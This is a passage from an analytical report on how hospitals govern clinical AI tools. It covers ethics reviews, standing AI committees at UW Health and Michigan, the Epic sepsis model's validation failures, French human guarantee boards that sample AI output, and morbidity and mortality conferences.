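Mika Hamer, one of Huber's co-authors, also studied what palliative care teams think of AI prognosis. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, reports that some of the doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains in that study worried that insurers might use a prediction to deny hospice care. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, covers hospice in the last six months of life, so a prediction that someone will live longer could become a reason to refuse coverage. People who arrange hospice care are well placed to anticipate this problem, which software designers might miss.

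Palliative care staff can't speak for patients, though. *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists* (Rhee, Miller and colleagues, 2026) included six patients among its 22 participants. If one patient in ten has a particular objection to a tool, about half of all random groups of six patients will include no one who has it (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Stanford's 17 interviewees came from four groups, an average of about four per group, and for random groups of four patients the proportion rises to about two-thirds. Interviews with so few people can reveal a conflict, but if no one raises a subject, that doesn't mean everyone agrees about it.

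### The case for involving ethicists early

The ethicist Michael Zimmer argues that hospitals should involve ethicists when they first consider a tool, rather than after choosing or deploying it. He told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use*, that the developers and information technology teams who often make purchasing decisions may miss risks that appear later in practice. Before signing a contract, a hospital can insist on restricted access or refuse the tool. Once it has paid for the software and trained the staff, changing course is expensive, and the people who chose the tool have a reason to defend it.

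Developers could instead answer a list of ethical questions themselves. A programme that funds AI research on ageing asked its grant applicants to do this, and Anna Wexler and her colleagues analysed the answers. Two-thirds of the applicants promised extra protections for people who lacked the capacity to consent, but few explained how they would assess capacity. Without a way to assess it, the protections may never reach the people who need them. These were research proposals, not tools in use, but they suggest that a questionnaire works poorly unless somebody with relevant knowledge reads the answers and asks further questions.

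But an early review can't show how staff will respond to the output once the tool is in use, no matter how many people the ethicists interview.

### Reassessment after deployment

Stanford did plan to reassess the leg artery tool. Every quarter in the first year, and then annually if the process was stable, the data science team would decide whether to keep the model, update it or recommend retiring it. Large changes in the patients' data, the predictions or the number of people who took the test would count as warning signs. Because a diagnosis can follow the prediction by up to a year, the team couldn't rely on the usual accuracy figures and planned to monitor the patients diagnosed early in that period. It also planned a randomised trial of the screening programme.

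The plan assigns these tasks to data scientists, software staff, a clinician who champions the tool and the manager responsible for the service, but none to an ethicist or a patient. The team would break down the tool's predictions by age, race, sex and ethnicity, but the plan lists no such breakdown for who completes the test or gets treatment. The team could therefore carry out every check without addressing the ethicists' concern about women and non-white patients.

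Stanford also continued to work on advance care planning. It presented its programme in an award submission, Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023). *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) deals with audits of models for this purpose. A statistical audit can show whether predictions are equally reliable for different groups, but not whether staff use them for something patients would object to. Neither Callahan and colleagues nor Char reports a second round of interviews after a tool went into use. Char leaves open whether the ethicists' recommendations lead to action and whether they help patients.

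Some effects of a mortality model can be seen only after it is deployed. In the Palliative Connect study, another such model's predictions triggered palliative care consultations for hospital patients. *Recognising dying*, a review of ways to identify patients near the end of life, reports that consultations rose by 74% and documentation of advance care planning by 38%, but that the patients' own medical teams accepted only 57% of the triggered consultations. The refusals may have been sensible decisions by doctors who knew their patients, or missed chances to help. An ethicist could find out which by reading a sample of the refused cases and talking to the doctors.

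The same approach would work for the concerns from the Stanford interviews. Electronic record systems usually log who opens what, so a hospital could check whether people outside the advance care planning programme were looking at the mortality scores and ask them why.

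## University of Wisconsin Health: a standing committee for AI tools

A hospital has to keep checking an AI tool for as long as it uses the tool, and a standing committee is one way to arrange those checks. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe such a committee at University of Wisconsin Health (UW Health), the Madison hospital system where several of them worked.

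At first, UW Health set up a separate working group for each AI tool. Each group knew its own tool well, but nobody oversaw all the groups or held them to the same standard. The hospital therefore created the Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee and made the groups its sub-committees. The committee sets the rules and decides which proposals to pursue, while each sub-committee examines one tool in detail. The committee reports to the hospital's existing clinical and informatics leaders.

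Members come from medicine, data science, informatics, hospital operations and other fields. Brian Patterson, UW Health's director of predictive analytics and one of Liao's co-authors, said in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *At UW Health, Steady Progress in Advancing AI* (2022) that a committee with every possible stakeholder would soon become unwieldy, so this one finds the right people for each tool. These people often include nurses, who receive many of the alerts.

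### From proposal to retirement

Anyone who wants to use an AI tool fills in the first part of an intake form and discusses it with the committee. If the committee decides to proceed, it appoints a sub-committee to complete the rest of the form, which is required before the tool can be approved. The sub-committee continues to meet after deployment, at intervals that suit the tool, and the hospital periodically decides whether to keep, update or retire it. Liao and colleagues don't say how often the main committee meets.

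The committee applies five principles:

1. The hospital tests the tool on its own data, and clinicians check the predictions against an appropriate outcome.
2. The evaluation covers accuracy and practical matters such as the alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health.
3. The output reaches the right person at the right time in a usable form, and leads to an intervention where possible.
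4. Monitoring continues in use, with criteria for re-evaluation, because patients' underlying risks may change.
5. Every stage takes account of autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (respecting patients' choices, helping them, treating them fairly and not harming them).

Patterson gave Healthcare Innovation an example of why the first principle matters. One hospital may record only the large doses of fluid it gives, while another also records the fluid that carries each drug into the vein. The same patient would seem to have received more fluid at the second hospital, so a model trained on one hospital's records may make errors with the other's.

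The committee oversees tools that affect clinical care, including those that predict length of stay or help manage beds. It excludes tools with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts which patients will pay their bills, and leaves research to the institutional review board. It may also exclude AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is well known. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know that a product contains AI if the vendor doesn't market it as an algorithm.

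The exclusion for devices makes more sense technically than ethically. A hospital that can't modify an X-ray program still decides whether the program may reorder the radiologist's queue, and therefore which patients wait longer.

### The early successes

By August 2022, the committee and its sub-committees had overseen ten successful deployments, two successful retirements and one "successful non-deployment", across nine applications. The non-deployment was a tool that performed too poorly to be deployed. The retired tools had worked but were no longer needed. One had predicted busy days in an emergency department so that the hospital could call in an extra doctor. It became unnecessary when the department grew busier and the hospital increased its regular staffing.

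These figures count decisions, and the people who reported them worked in the system. Liao and colleagues give no patient outcomes and no comparison with an earlier period or another hospital. The rejected tool is the best evidence that the process can find a fault, but they don't identify the tool or explain how it failed.

Liao and colleagues also cite the retirements, and the replacement of some models with better ones, as proof that monitoring works. But staff could have noticed without any monitoring that the emergency department had outgrown its model. It would be stronger evidence if the hospital had withdrawn a tool because monitoring found errors or poor performance. Liao and colleagues distinguish such withdrawals from retirements but report none. No later account of the committee's results appears to have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether all the tools continued to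 work well or monitoring missed problems.

### Ethicists, patients and the questions the criteria miss

The committee's ethics expertise includes a professor from the university's law school, and staff from the hospital's diversity office are also members. The committee keeps "a line of communication" with the hospital's medical bioethicists, which suggests that they aren't members. The law professor may effectively be an ethicist, since many law professors work on bioethics. Liao and colleagues mention no patient member.

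The University of Michigan's hospital system has a similar committee, whose rules appear in Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*.

| | UW Health | Michigan Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Sub-committees meet as their tool requires; no interval given for the main committee | Monthly, for 90 minutes |
| Ethics | Law professor; contact with bioethicists | One of nine voting units |
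| Patients | None mentioned | None; a representative of the patient experience office may attend as a guest |
| Test before use | Validation on the hospital's own data | Normally six months in the background |
| Approval | Voting rule not stated | Unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of nine units represented |

Under Michigan's rule, the ethics representative has a veto only at meetings they attend. Six other units can endorse a tool in the representative's absence.

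UW Health's criteria address several ethical questions well. Sub-committees check whether a tool performs equally well for different groups of patients, and they assess both the prediction and the intervention that follows from it. But the five principles don't cover whether patients know about the tool, who may see its output, or what happens when a patient disputes it. The intake form has steps for equity and other ethical issues, so it may cover some of these.

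The fifth principle is also much harder to apply than the others. A sub-committee can count alarms, but the principle includes no test for whether a tool respects autonomy. The mortality score that suggested comfort care for the woman on a home ventilator could satisfy the first four principles, and somebody would still have to notice that it conflicts with the fifth.

### The Epic sepsis model

The history of a widely used sepsis alert is better evidence that local review can find faults. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Liao and colleagues list a sepsis tool among UW Health's applications but don't say whether it was Epic's.

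*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

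The model gave 6,971 stays a score of 6 or more, the hospital's threshold for an alert. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Doctors had already started antibiotics promptly for most of the 843, which left 183 patients whom the alert might have helped, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment began.

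A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults shows how easily a local test that counts predictions from the whole hospital stay could miss this fault and lead a committee to approve the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model was 87% accurate when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% accurate when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis.

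Results also differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model in outside evaluations. A nine-hospital study, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at another.

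A small hospital could find a fault this large without a research department. If staff review 50 sepsis cases and find that the model flagged a third of them in time, the true share is probably between about 20% and 46%. That is enough to show that the alert misses most cases, but 50 cases are too few to compare groups of patients.

### What Epic and the hospitals did

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of organ failure. In a statement quoted in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first version. The change addressed one of the main criticisms from Michigan, but its timing doesn't prove the criticism caused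 it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four American health systems. The second version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. The researchers found no sign that the second version performed unusually well or badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

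The score threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many more cases. Staff would still have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The test may overstate the model's performance because it counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, which left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

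Many health care organisations kept using the old version for years after its fault was found. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Even Michigan used the first version for live alerts until it adopted the second in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. Michigan may have had good reasons for the delay, such as the lack of a better tool, but its AI committee must have known about the problem, because Singh headed the committee by late 2021.

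### Drift and routine monitoring

An AI tool that passes its first test can also become less accurate later because of drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice after deployment. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat an order for a lactate test as a warning sign, because doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital starts to require the test more often, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, and the model becomes less accurate although nobody has altered it.

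Covid-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) starts from Michigan's decision to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. Across 24 hospitals, the number of patients fell by 35% between three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

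Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some probably needed attention. Singh told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had found the volume "untenable" and that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

Nurses, not routine monitoring, prompted the pause. A weekly check of the share of patients with alerts might have prompted it about as quickly. In the pooled figures, that share was 9% in the week of the first case, 11% the next week and 15% the week after. A rule requiring a review whenever the share rose to one and a half times its usual level would have triggered one at the end of the third week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, so the review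 would have come a few days before the pause at most.

Monitoring helps more when drift is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates this with 100 intensive care patients, 11 of whom have sepsis. A model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more of the 11 in 2017 to 2019 than in the original period, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. Staff are unlikely to notice a decline spread over many years, but a yearly comparison with the original results could reveal it.

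### Whether patients became safer

None of this shows that patients became safer, because a more accurate alert helps only if staff act on it in time. Wong and colleagues state that their 2026 study wasn't designed to measure the second version's effect on outcomes such as deaths.

Switching off a poor alert can also do harm. The pause at Michigan spared nurses many false alarms, which left them more time for other patients. But the earlier data included 183 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Without alerts, some patients like them may wait longer for treatment. Nobody appears to have measured whether the benefit of the pause outweighed the harm from such delays.

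MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that patients received treatment sooner in its study of a sepsis early-warning system that alerted emergency department pharmacists as well as doctors. This supports using a well-designed alert, but the study didn't test whether a committee's review makes an alert safer. Researchers could test this by having hospitals begin regular reviews at different times, in random order, and comparing treatment delays and deaths before and after each hospital started.

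### Which committee should do this work

A hospital could assign the work to its clinical ethics committee, a new technology ethics committee, or an AI governance committee that includes an ethicist. No study appears to have compared these options.

The best reason to choose the clinical ethics committee is that it has experience with patients' disputes and no stake in the tool's success. But it usually reviews one case at a time, and some faults only show up across many cases. *Ethics, Equity, and Institutional Accountability* (2026), a chapter in an online book about AI in academic hospitals, discusses a well-known program that used patients' past health care costs to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. A committee examining a single low score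 would probably have found nothing odd, and the typical ethics service sees too few cases to notice the pattern.

The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*, an essay by Alan Cossitt, argues for a separate technology ethics committee. Cossitt is a hospital chaplain who developed one of the first commercial neural networks. He argues that clinical ethics committees mostly deal with clinical questions, while technology raises wider ones, such as whether patients should have to opt in to a predictive algorithm and when a hospital may track its staff's location. UW Health's committee wouldn't normally consider staff tracking because it oversees only tools that affect clinical care. A separate committee could understand the technology and still be free to ask whether the hospital should use it.

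However, Cossitt doesn't explain what power the new committee would have or give an example of such a committee at work. Ethics programmes are already short of resources, and another committee would need members, staff time and access to records. It would also be one more body that has to be told about a problem before it can help.

An AI governance committee already has the records and can refuse a tool, change its threshold or withdraw it. Liao and colleagues argue that ethical rules work best alongside the technical ones, because every sub-committee then has to apply both. The Epic model supports their argument, because choosing its threshold is partly a statistical decision and partly an ethical one about how many missed cases the hospital will accept to spare its nurses false alarms. An ethicist who joins after the threshold is set has much less influence on it.

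The objection is that such committees exist partly to get AI into use, and one ethicist may have little influence among people who build or buy the tools. When the chair of Yale New Haven Health's AI committee described its members to HealthLeaders, he listed mainly chief officers for information, data and quality, along with experts who develop and implement AI tools, and didn't mention an ethicist.

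The governance committee is still the best choice for reviewing tools, provided that the ethicist has a vote and the committee can't approve a tool without an ethicist present. It should also include a patient, which neither UW Health's committee nor Michigan's appears to do. The clinical ethics committee should continue to handle disputes about one patient's care. The two committees need a fixed arrangement for referring problems with a tool to the governance committee and individual cases to the clinical ethics committee.

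Even then, the governance committee would mostly see rates and averages, so the ethicist also needs to read individual recommendations alongside the patients' records.

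## France: boards that review samples of AI output

In France, a human guarantee board (*collège de garantie humaine*) is a group of health professionals, patients and designers that supervises an AI tool in use. At regular intervals, it takes a sample of records that the tool has already processed and compares the tool's recommendations with what a human professional would have advised. Because the sample can include recommendations that nobody questioned, the board can find errors that ethics consultation on request tends to miss.

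Such boards have reviewed real samples, but the best-documented example is a dental programme in care homes and centres for disabled people rather than in hospitals. Most descriptions of it come from David Gruson, a former hospital director who co-founded Ethik-IA, the group that proposed the principle behind the boards.

### Where the principle came from

In 2017, Ethik-IA, whose members include academics in law, technology and social science, proposed a "human guarantee" for AI in health care. The master's thesis *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé* (Allouche, 2021) traces the idea to a thriller by Gruson in which an AI system produces vaccines during an epidemic. Gruson thought the system would be implausible unless humans supervised it, and people who read his draft told him the idea could be useful in law.

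Gruson wanted France to adopt AI. He thought it would be unethical to block tools that could help patients, and that heavy regulation might leave the country dependent on products from places with weaker protections. But he also feared that doctors and patients would stop questioning a system that draws on 500,000 cases, and that the majority's needs would take priority over those of unusual patients, such as the woman on a home ventilator whose mortality score came mostly from data on people unlike her.

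The national advisory committee on bioethics (CCNE) took up the principle in its opinion 129, ahead of a revision of the bioethics law. In the passage Allouche quotes, the CCNE calls for human supervision of every use of digital technology in health care and says that anyone who wishes should be able to reach a human who can give them all the information about their care. This definition doesn't mention a board, although Gruson later told a conference that the CCNE had recommended one. In opinion 130 (2019), the CCNE asked for humans to check the quality of the data, whether the analysis suits the question, and, using independent data, whether the results are accurate.

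Gruson took the idea of boards to parliament. Members of the National Assembly heard him in October 2018, and he later appeared before the committee on the bioethics bill (Assemblée nationale, 2019). The data protection authority, CNIL, commented on the bill in July 2019. It asked whether people should adjust an algorithm's settings based on a series of decisions rather than each one, which is close to what a board does.

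### What Article 17 requires

The rules on AI are in Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021. Gruson, in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, an article from 2022, quotes its main provisions:

- A professional who decides to use a medical device with an algorithm trained on massive data must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, learns of the resulting interpretation.
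- The professionals concerned must know about the use of the algorithm and have access to its results and to the patient data behind them.
- The designers must make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works.

Gruson acknowledges that the words "human guarantee" appear in the documents that accompanied the bill but not in the article itself. The provisions he quotes don't require a board or a review of sampled records. Yet he writes that the article obliges everyone who designs or uses medical AI to supervise it "in real life". That reading is generous, because a hospital could inform every patient and give every doctor access to the results without checking whether the results were right.

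The duty to inform patients applies only to medical devices. Most generative AI in care settings currently falls outside the legal definition of a device, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from CNIL and the national health authority HAS. A doctor who asks a general chatbot to suggest an antibiotic may therefore have no duty under Article 17 to tell the patient. According to the guide, the government was still preparing the detailed rules for this part of the law four and a half years after the law was adopted.

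### How a board is supposed to work

Gruson wants professionals, patients and designers to agree on the critical points at which humans should check the system. For a program that reorders a radiologist's queue, a critical point could be the X-rays it leaves unmarked. He doesn't want a person to check every step, because he thinks this would block innovation.

The table compares the board that Gruson proposed to parliament with the pilot run by UFSBD, the French dental profession's association for oral health.

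| | Gruson's proposal | UFSBD's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Doctors, other health professionals and patient representatives | Dentists appointed by UFSBD, in discussion with the manufacturer |
| Records per review | Several dozen | No figure given |
| Selection | No method given | Random |
| Question | Was the algorithm's diagnosis appropriate? | What would a dentist have advised? |
| Frequency | Every two to three months | Five reviews by October 2022 |
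| Power to demand changes | None stated | None stated; the manufacturer agreed to some corrections |

Random selection is a fair way to assess the tool because nobody can pick out its worst mistakes, but it does little to protect the unusual patients Gruson worried about. If long-term ventilator users make up 5% of patients, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 40 would include about two of them, too few to reveal a pattern. A board that wants to protect small groups has to add their records deliberately.

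The boards also have no stated powers. A board that can only advise depends on the manufacturer's willingness to act on its advice, although a hospital could strengthen the board's position by agreeing in advance to suspend a tool if the board finds a serious fault.

### The dental pilot

UFSBD (2026) dates its framework for human supervision of AI to 2019. The pilot covered Oralien, a programme for people in care homes and disability centres. Every six months, or sooner if a resident is in pain, a carer photographs the inside of the resident's mouth with a smartphone and a device that controls the lighting. Software from the company DentalMonitoring checks the photographs for more than 130 kinds of finding and combines the results with answers to a questionnaire. It then produces a report with recommendations for the staff, such as monitoring the diet of a resident who chews poorly. The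 resident's dentist or doctor also receives the report.

Gruson described the reviews at a conference in October 2022, and his account appears in the proceedings, UFSBD's *Prévention bucco-dentaire et handicap, la e-santé un véritable atout !* (2023). The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. The team randomly selected records that the software had already processed.
2. It removed all traces of the software's output.
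3. Dentists appointed by UFSBD reviewed the records, using a standard form for their findings.
4. The team looked for differences between the dentists' advice and the software's, and discussed them with DentalMonitoring.

The team carried out five reviews. Gruson didn't say when they began, but if they started in 2019, they took place every seven to nine months on average, much less often than he had proposed to parliament.

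He described the results as reassuring and said that the discussions had led to corrections on some secondary points. The only correction he named concerned Visco-gel, a soft lining material for dentures. He said the corrections didn't all concern the algorithm, because such reviews can also show where professionals need more training. This is an advantage over a purely statistical audit, which might show that carers often ignore a recommendation but not that they misunderstand it.

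Gruson gave no figures for records, disagreements, errors or corrections, and nobody appears to have published any since. No published study compares residents' pain, infections or emergency visits with and without the reviews. The pilot suggests that dentists can carry out this kind of review and that a manufacturer may respond to it, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviews caught or whether they prevented any harm.

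Even a count of disagreements wouldn't show how often the software was wrong. If dentists reviewed 60 records and disagreed with the software about six, it could be wrong in all six cases or in none. Benoît Perrier, now UFSBD's president, told the conference that dentists who meet a patient face to face sometimes recommend too much, whereas the AI makes the right recommendation. He may be right about some cases, but confirming that would require examining the residents or finding out what happened to them later. The dentists also appear to have worked from the same records as the software, so both would have missed any problem that the photographs didn't show.

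The people who ran the pilot had an interest in its success. According to DentalMonitoring's chief operating officer, UFSBD helped the company develop the engine that produces the recommendations, then chose the dentists who checked them. UFSBD and Ethik-IA designed the review method together. Gruson said that the designer of an AI system may decide what its human guarantee consists of, as long as it involves a trusted professional body. This arrangement probably makes manufacturers more willing to take part. Nobody outside the project appears to have confirmed the results, though they may still be correct. A hospital that copies the method should include reviewers who had no part in building or choosing the tool.

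### The search for a hospital board

At the same conference, Gruson said that 11 human guarantee schemes existed, in fields including radiology, laboratory medicine and pharmacy. He also mentioned a plan for a board at Saint-Joseph hospital to cover AI in the emergency department, pharmacy and radiology. No account of that board's work, or of any other hospital board's reviews, appears to have been published.

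Two years later, boards still seem to have been uncommon in hospitals. Heard and Gruson (2024), in *IA et Santé*, a policy paper for the think tank Terra Nova, proposed making them standard in hospitals and including their work in the indicators of hospital quality. They observed that human control of AI varied in practice, and asked for support for the time doctors spend designing supervision. That request is sensible, because someone has to read the records, and the French proposals otherwise include little about who would pay for this work.

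Gruson has a professional interest in the spread of these boards. In 2022 he also directed the health programme of Luminess, a company that helps hospitals plan their use of AI and handle its ethical regulation. He says that the World Health Organization and the drafters of the EU's AI law adopted the human guarantee principle, and that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cited the dental pilot as a reference method. Even if he is right, this support for the idea of human supervision doesn't show that the boards find errors.

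Allouche is more cautious. After interviewing seven designers and health professionals, she concluded that the principle is necessary but insufficient. In her view, it only partly protects doctors and patients and doesn't settle who is responsible when an AI system contributes to an error. However, seven interviews can't show what most professionals think, and she relied on a conversation with Gruson and material from Ethik-IA for the principle's origins.

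### What HAS and CNIL ask of hospitals

HAS certifies French hospitals, much as the Joint Commission accredits American ones. Its inspectors apply two criteria on digital technology in care from September 2025, according to HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'IA en contexte de soins* (2025). HAS and CNIL wrote their draft guide partly to help hospitals meet these criteria. They invited comments on the draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026). Mondaq's *The CNIL and the French National Authority for Health join forces* reported that the final version was due in the second quarter of 2026, but it does not appear to have been published, so the recommendations could still change.

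The draft combines existing legal duties with recommendations that hospitals can adapt to their size. Renner and colleagues suggest that large hospitals set up an AI committee of clinicians, lawyers, engineers, security specialists and patient representatives, with an ethics adviser if one is available. A medium-sized hospital could instead appoint one person to coordinate its AI work. In either case, the hospital should first list every AI tool in use or planned, with its version, purpose, users and method of monitoring, and update the list at least once a year. A board could use this list as a starting point for choosing what to sample.

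The draft recommends giving staff a way to raise an alert or appeal when an AI system makes care worse, or when its recommendation conflicts with a clinician's judgement. The hospital could assign these appeals to its internal ethics committee, its quality unit or its medical management. It could also share an annual summary of the number of reports and what it did about them, which would be more informative than anything yet published about the boards. But these reviews happen only when someone raises a concern, so they share the main weakness of consultation on request.

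The recommendations on audits would help with the problems that nobody notices. Renner and colleagues want hospitals to carry out regular quality audits, especially of cases that the AI system missed, because staff who trust the system too much may miss them too. They also recommend that hospitals:

- keep the AI system's results in a separate, labelled part of the patient's record
- log the date, time, user and result of each analysis
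- record whether the professional took the result into account, and the reasons for any disagreement
- add a box for AI to the forms on which staff report incidents
- collect cases of disagreement to look for biases in the system

A hospital that did all this could easily draw one sample of recommendations that clinicians followed and another of recommendations they overrode. A human guarantee board or an ethics committee could then read both samples.

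A professional must still supervise each decision, even if a board reviews a sample afterwards. HAS and CNIL interpret the current law as forbidding fully automated decisions about patients' care. They recommend that a human review every AI result when the decision has a major effect on treatment, such as leading to an invasive procedure. They consider it unlawful, for example, for a program to rule out a disease in some patients without a professional looking at those cases. In the draft, they acknowledge that there is no standard way to organise this supervision, and ask what specialty the supervisor should have and whether the supervisor should belong to the care team.

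The draft is less demanding about consent. It advises hospitals to inform patients about AI in routine care, at up to three levels, rather than seek specific consent. All patients would receive a general notice, those whose care involved a particular tool would find a sentence about it in their medical report, and those facing a special risk could get a full explanation beforehand. The suicide-risk score in the Vanderbilt case would probably justify a full explanation because the score could lead to detention.

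Some of the draft's advice on wording deserves an ethics committee's attention. The draft recommends explanations that focus on the expected benefits and avoid alarming terms, and it warns that a public list of tools might lead patients to refuse them. It also says that patients should understand the tools' limits, but a hospital in a hurry could easily leave the limits out of its explanations. Patients who had heard only about speed and safety could then make little use of their right to object.

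### AI use that a board can't see

The draft guide cites a July 2025 survey by the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of public hospitals, in which 65% of establishments already used AI in their routine work. Only 110 establishments took part, so 65% is about 72 of them. Those with AI projects may have been more likely to answer, so the share among all public hospitals may be lower. The figure doesn't show how many of the establishments using AI checked its output.

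Hospital staff also use AI services other than the official tools. Renner and colleagues report that the university hospital in Nancy counted 440,000 connections by its staff to personal generative AI services in August 2025, and that the one in Montpellier measured a similar volume. Many of these connections probably had nothing to do with patients, and one conversation may involve several connections. But when a doctor uses a private phone to ask a chatbot about a treatment, the hospital has no copy of the exchange, so a board can't include it in a sample.

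The draft recommends that hospitals train staff about the risks, publish a list of forbidden and approved uses, and encourage staff to use tools the hospital has validated. If a validated tool stores questions and answers, a board could review at least some of the advice that staff now get from their own phones.

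## Morbidity and mortality conferences for AI failures

A board can find wrong recommendations by sampling an AI tool's output, but a hospital also needs to work out how a particular mistake happened and what to change. Surgeons have long done this for their own cases at morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings where clinicians reconstruct bad outcomes without assigning blame. In 2026, American clinicians and informatics specialists proposed a version for AI.

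### How the surgical conference works

In the early 1900s the American surgeon Ernest Codman tracked deaths and complications at his institution, and surgeons and anaesthetists began to discuss such cases at regular meetings (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, 2023). A meeting typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes. A doctor, often a trainee, summarises what happened to the patient, and the group discusses what went wrong and how to prevent it.

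In *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023) explain that a small team investigates the cause of a serious event, while a conference helps a larger group learn from it. At one hospital they studied, staff completed a formal analysis of causes before each conference. AI failures need this preparation even more, because nobody can retrieve a software log during a discussion.

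Morbidity and mortality conferences are meant to be free of blame, but often they are not. De Vos and colleagues describe a children's surgery department that redesigned its conference to look for faults in the system. Before the redesign, nearly all the errors it identified were individual, and afterward it still classified 79% of failures as individual. De Vos and colleagues advise against conclusions such as "be more careful next time". That conclusion is especially tempting with AI, since a doctor could nearly always have checked the output.

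### What the conferences achieve

The evidence on learning is plentiful but weak. Slater, Sekhon and colleagues (2020), in *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery*, reviewed 21 studies of changes to surgical conferences. Most took place in a single department and relied on participants' questionnaires. Participants generally said they learned more from shorter, more standardised presentations. Few studies tested what they had learned, but in one that did, multiple-choice test scores rose after a department adopted a standard format.

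Newer studies have much the same limits. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found 16 studies, 13 of them surveys, and concluded that there was too little evidence to say how best to run a conference. The review excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so it can't show whether patients benefit. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) tested a presentation template by rating presentations before and after its introduction. In *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a French survey of 698 participants, 91% were satisfied with how their conference ran, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether conferences work, as it is for ethics consultation.

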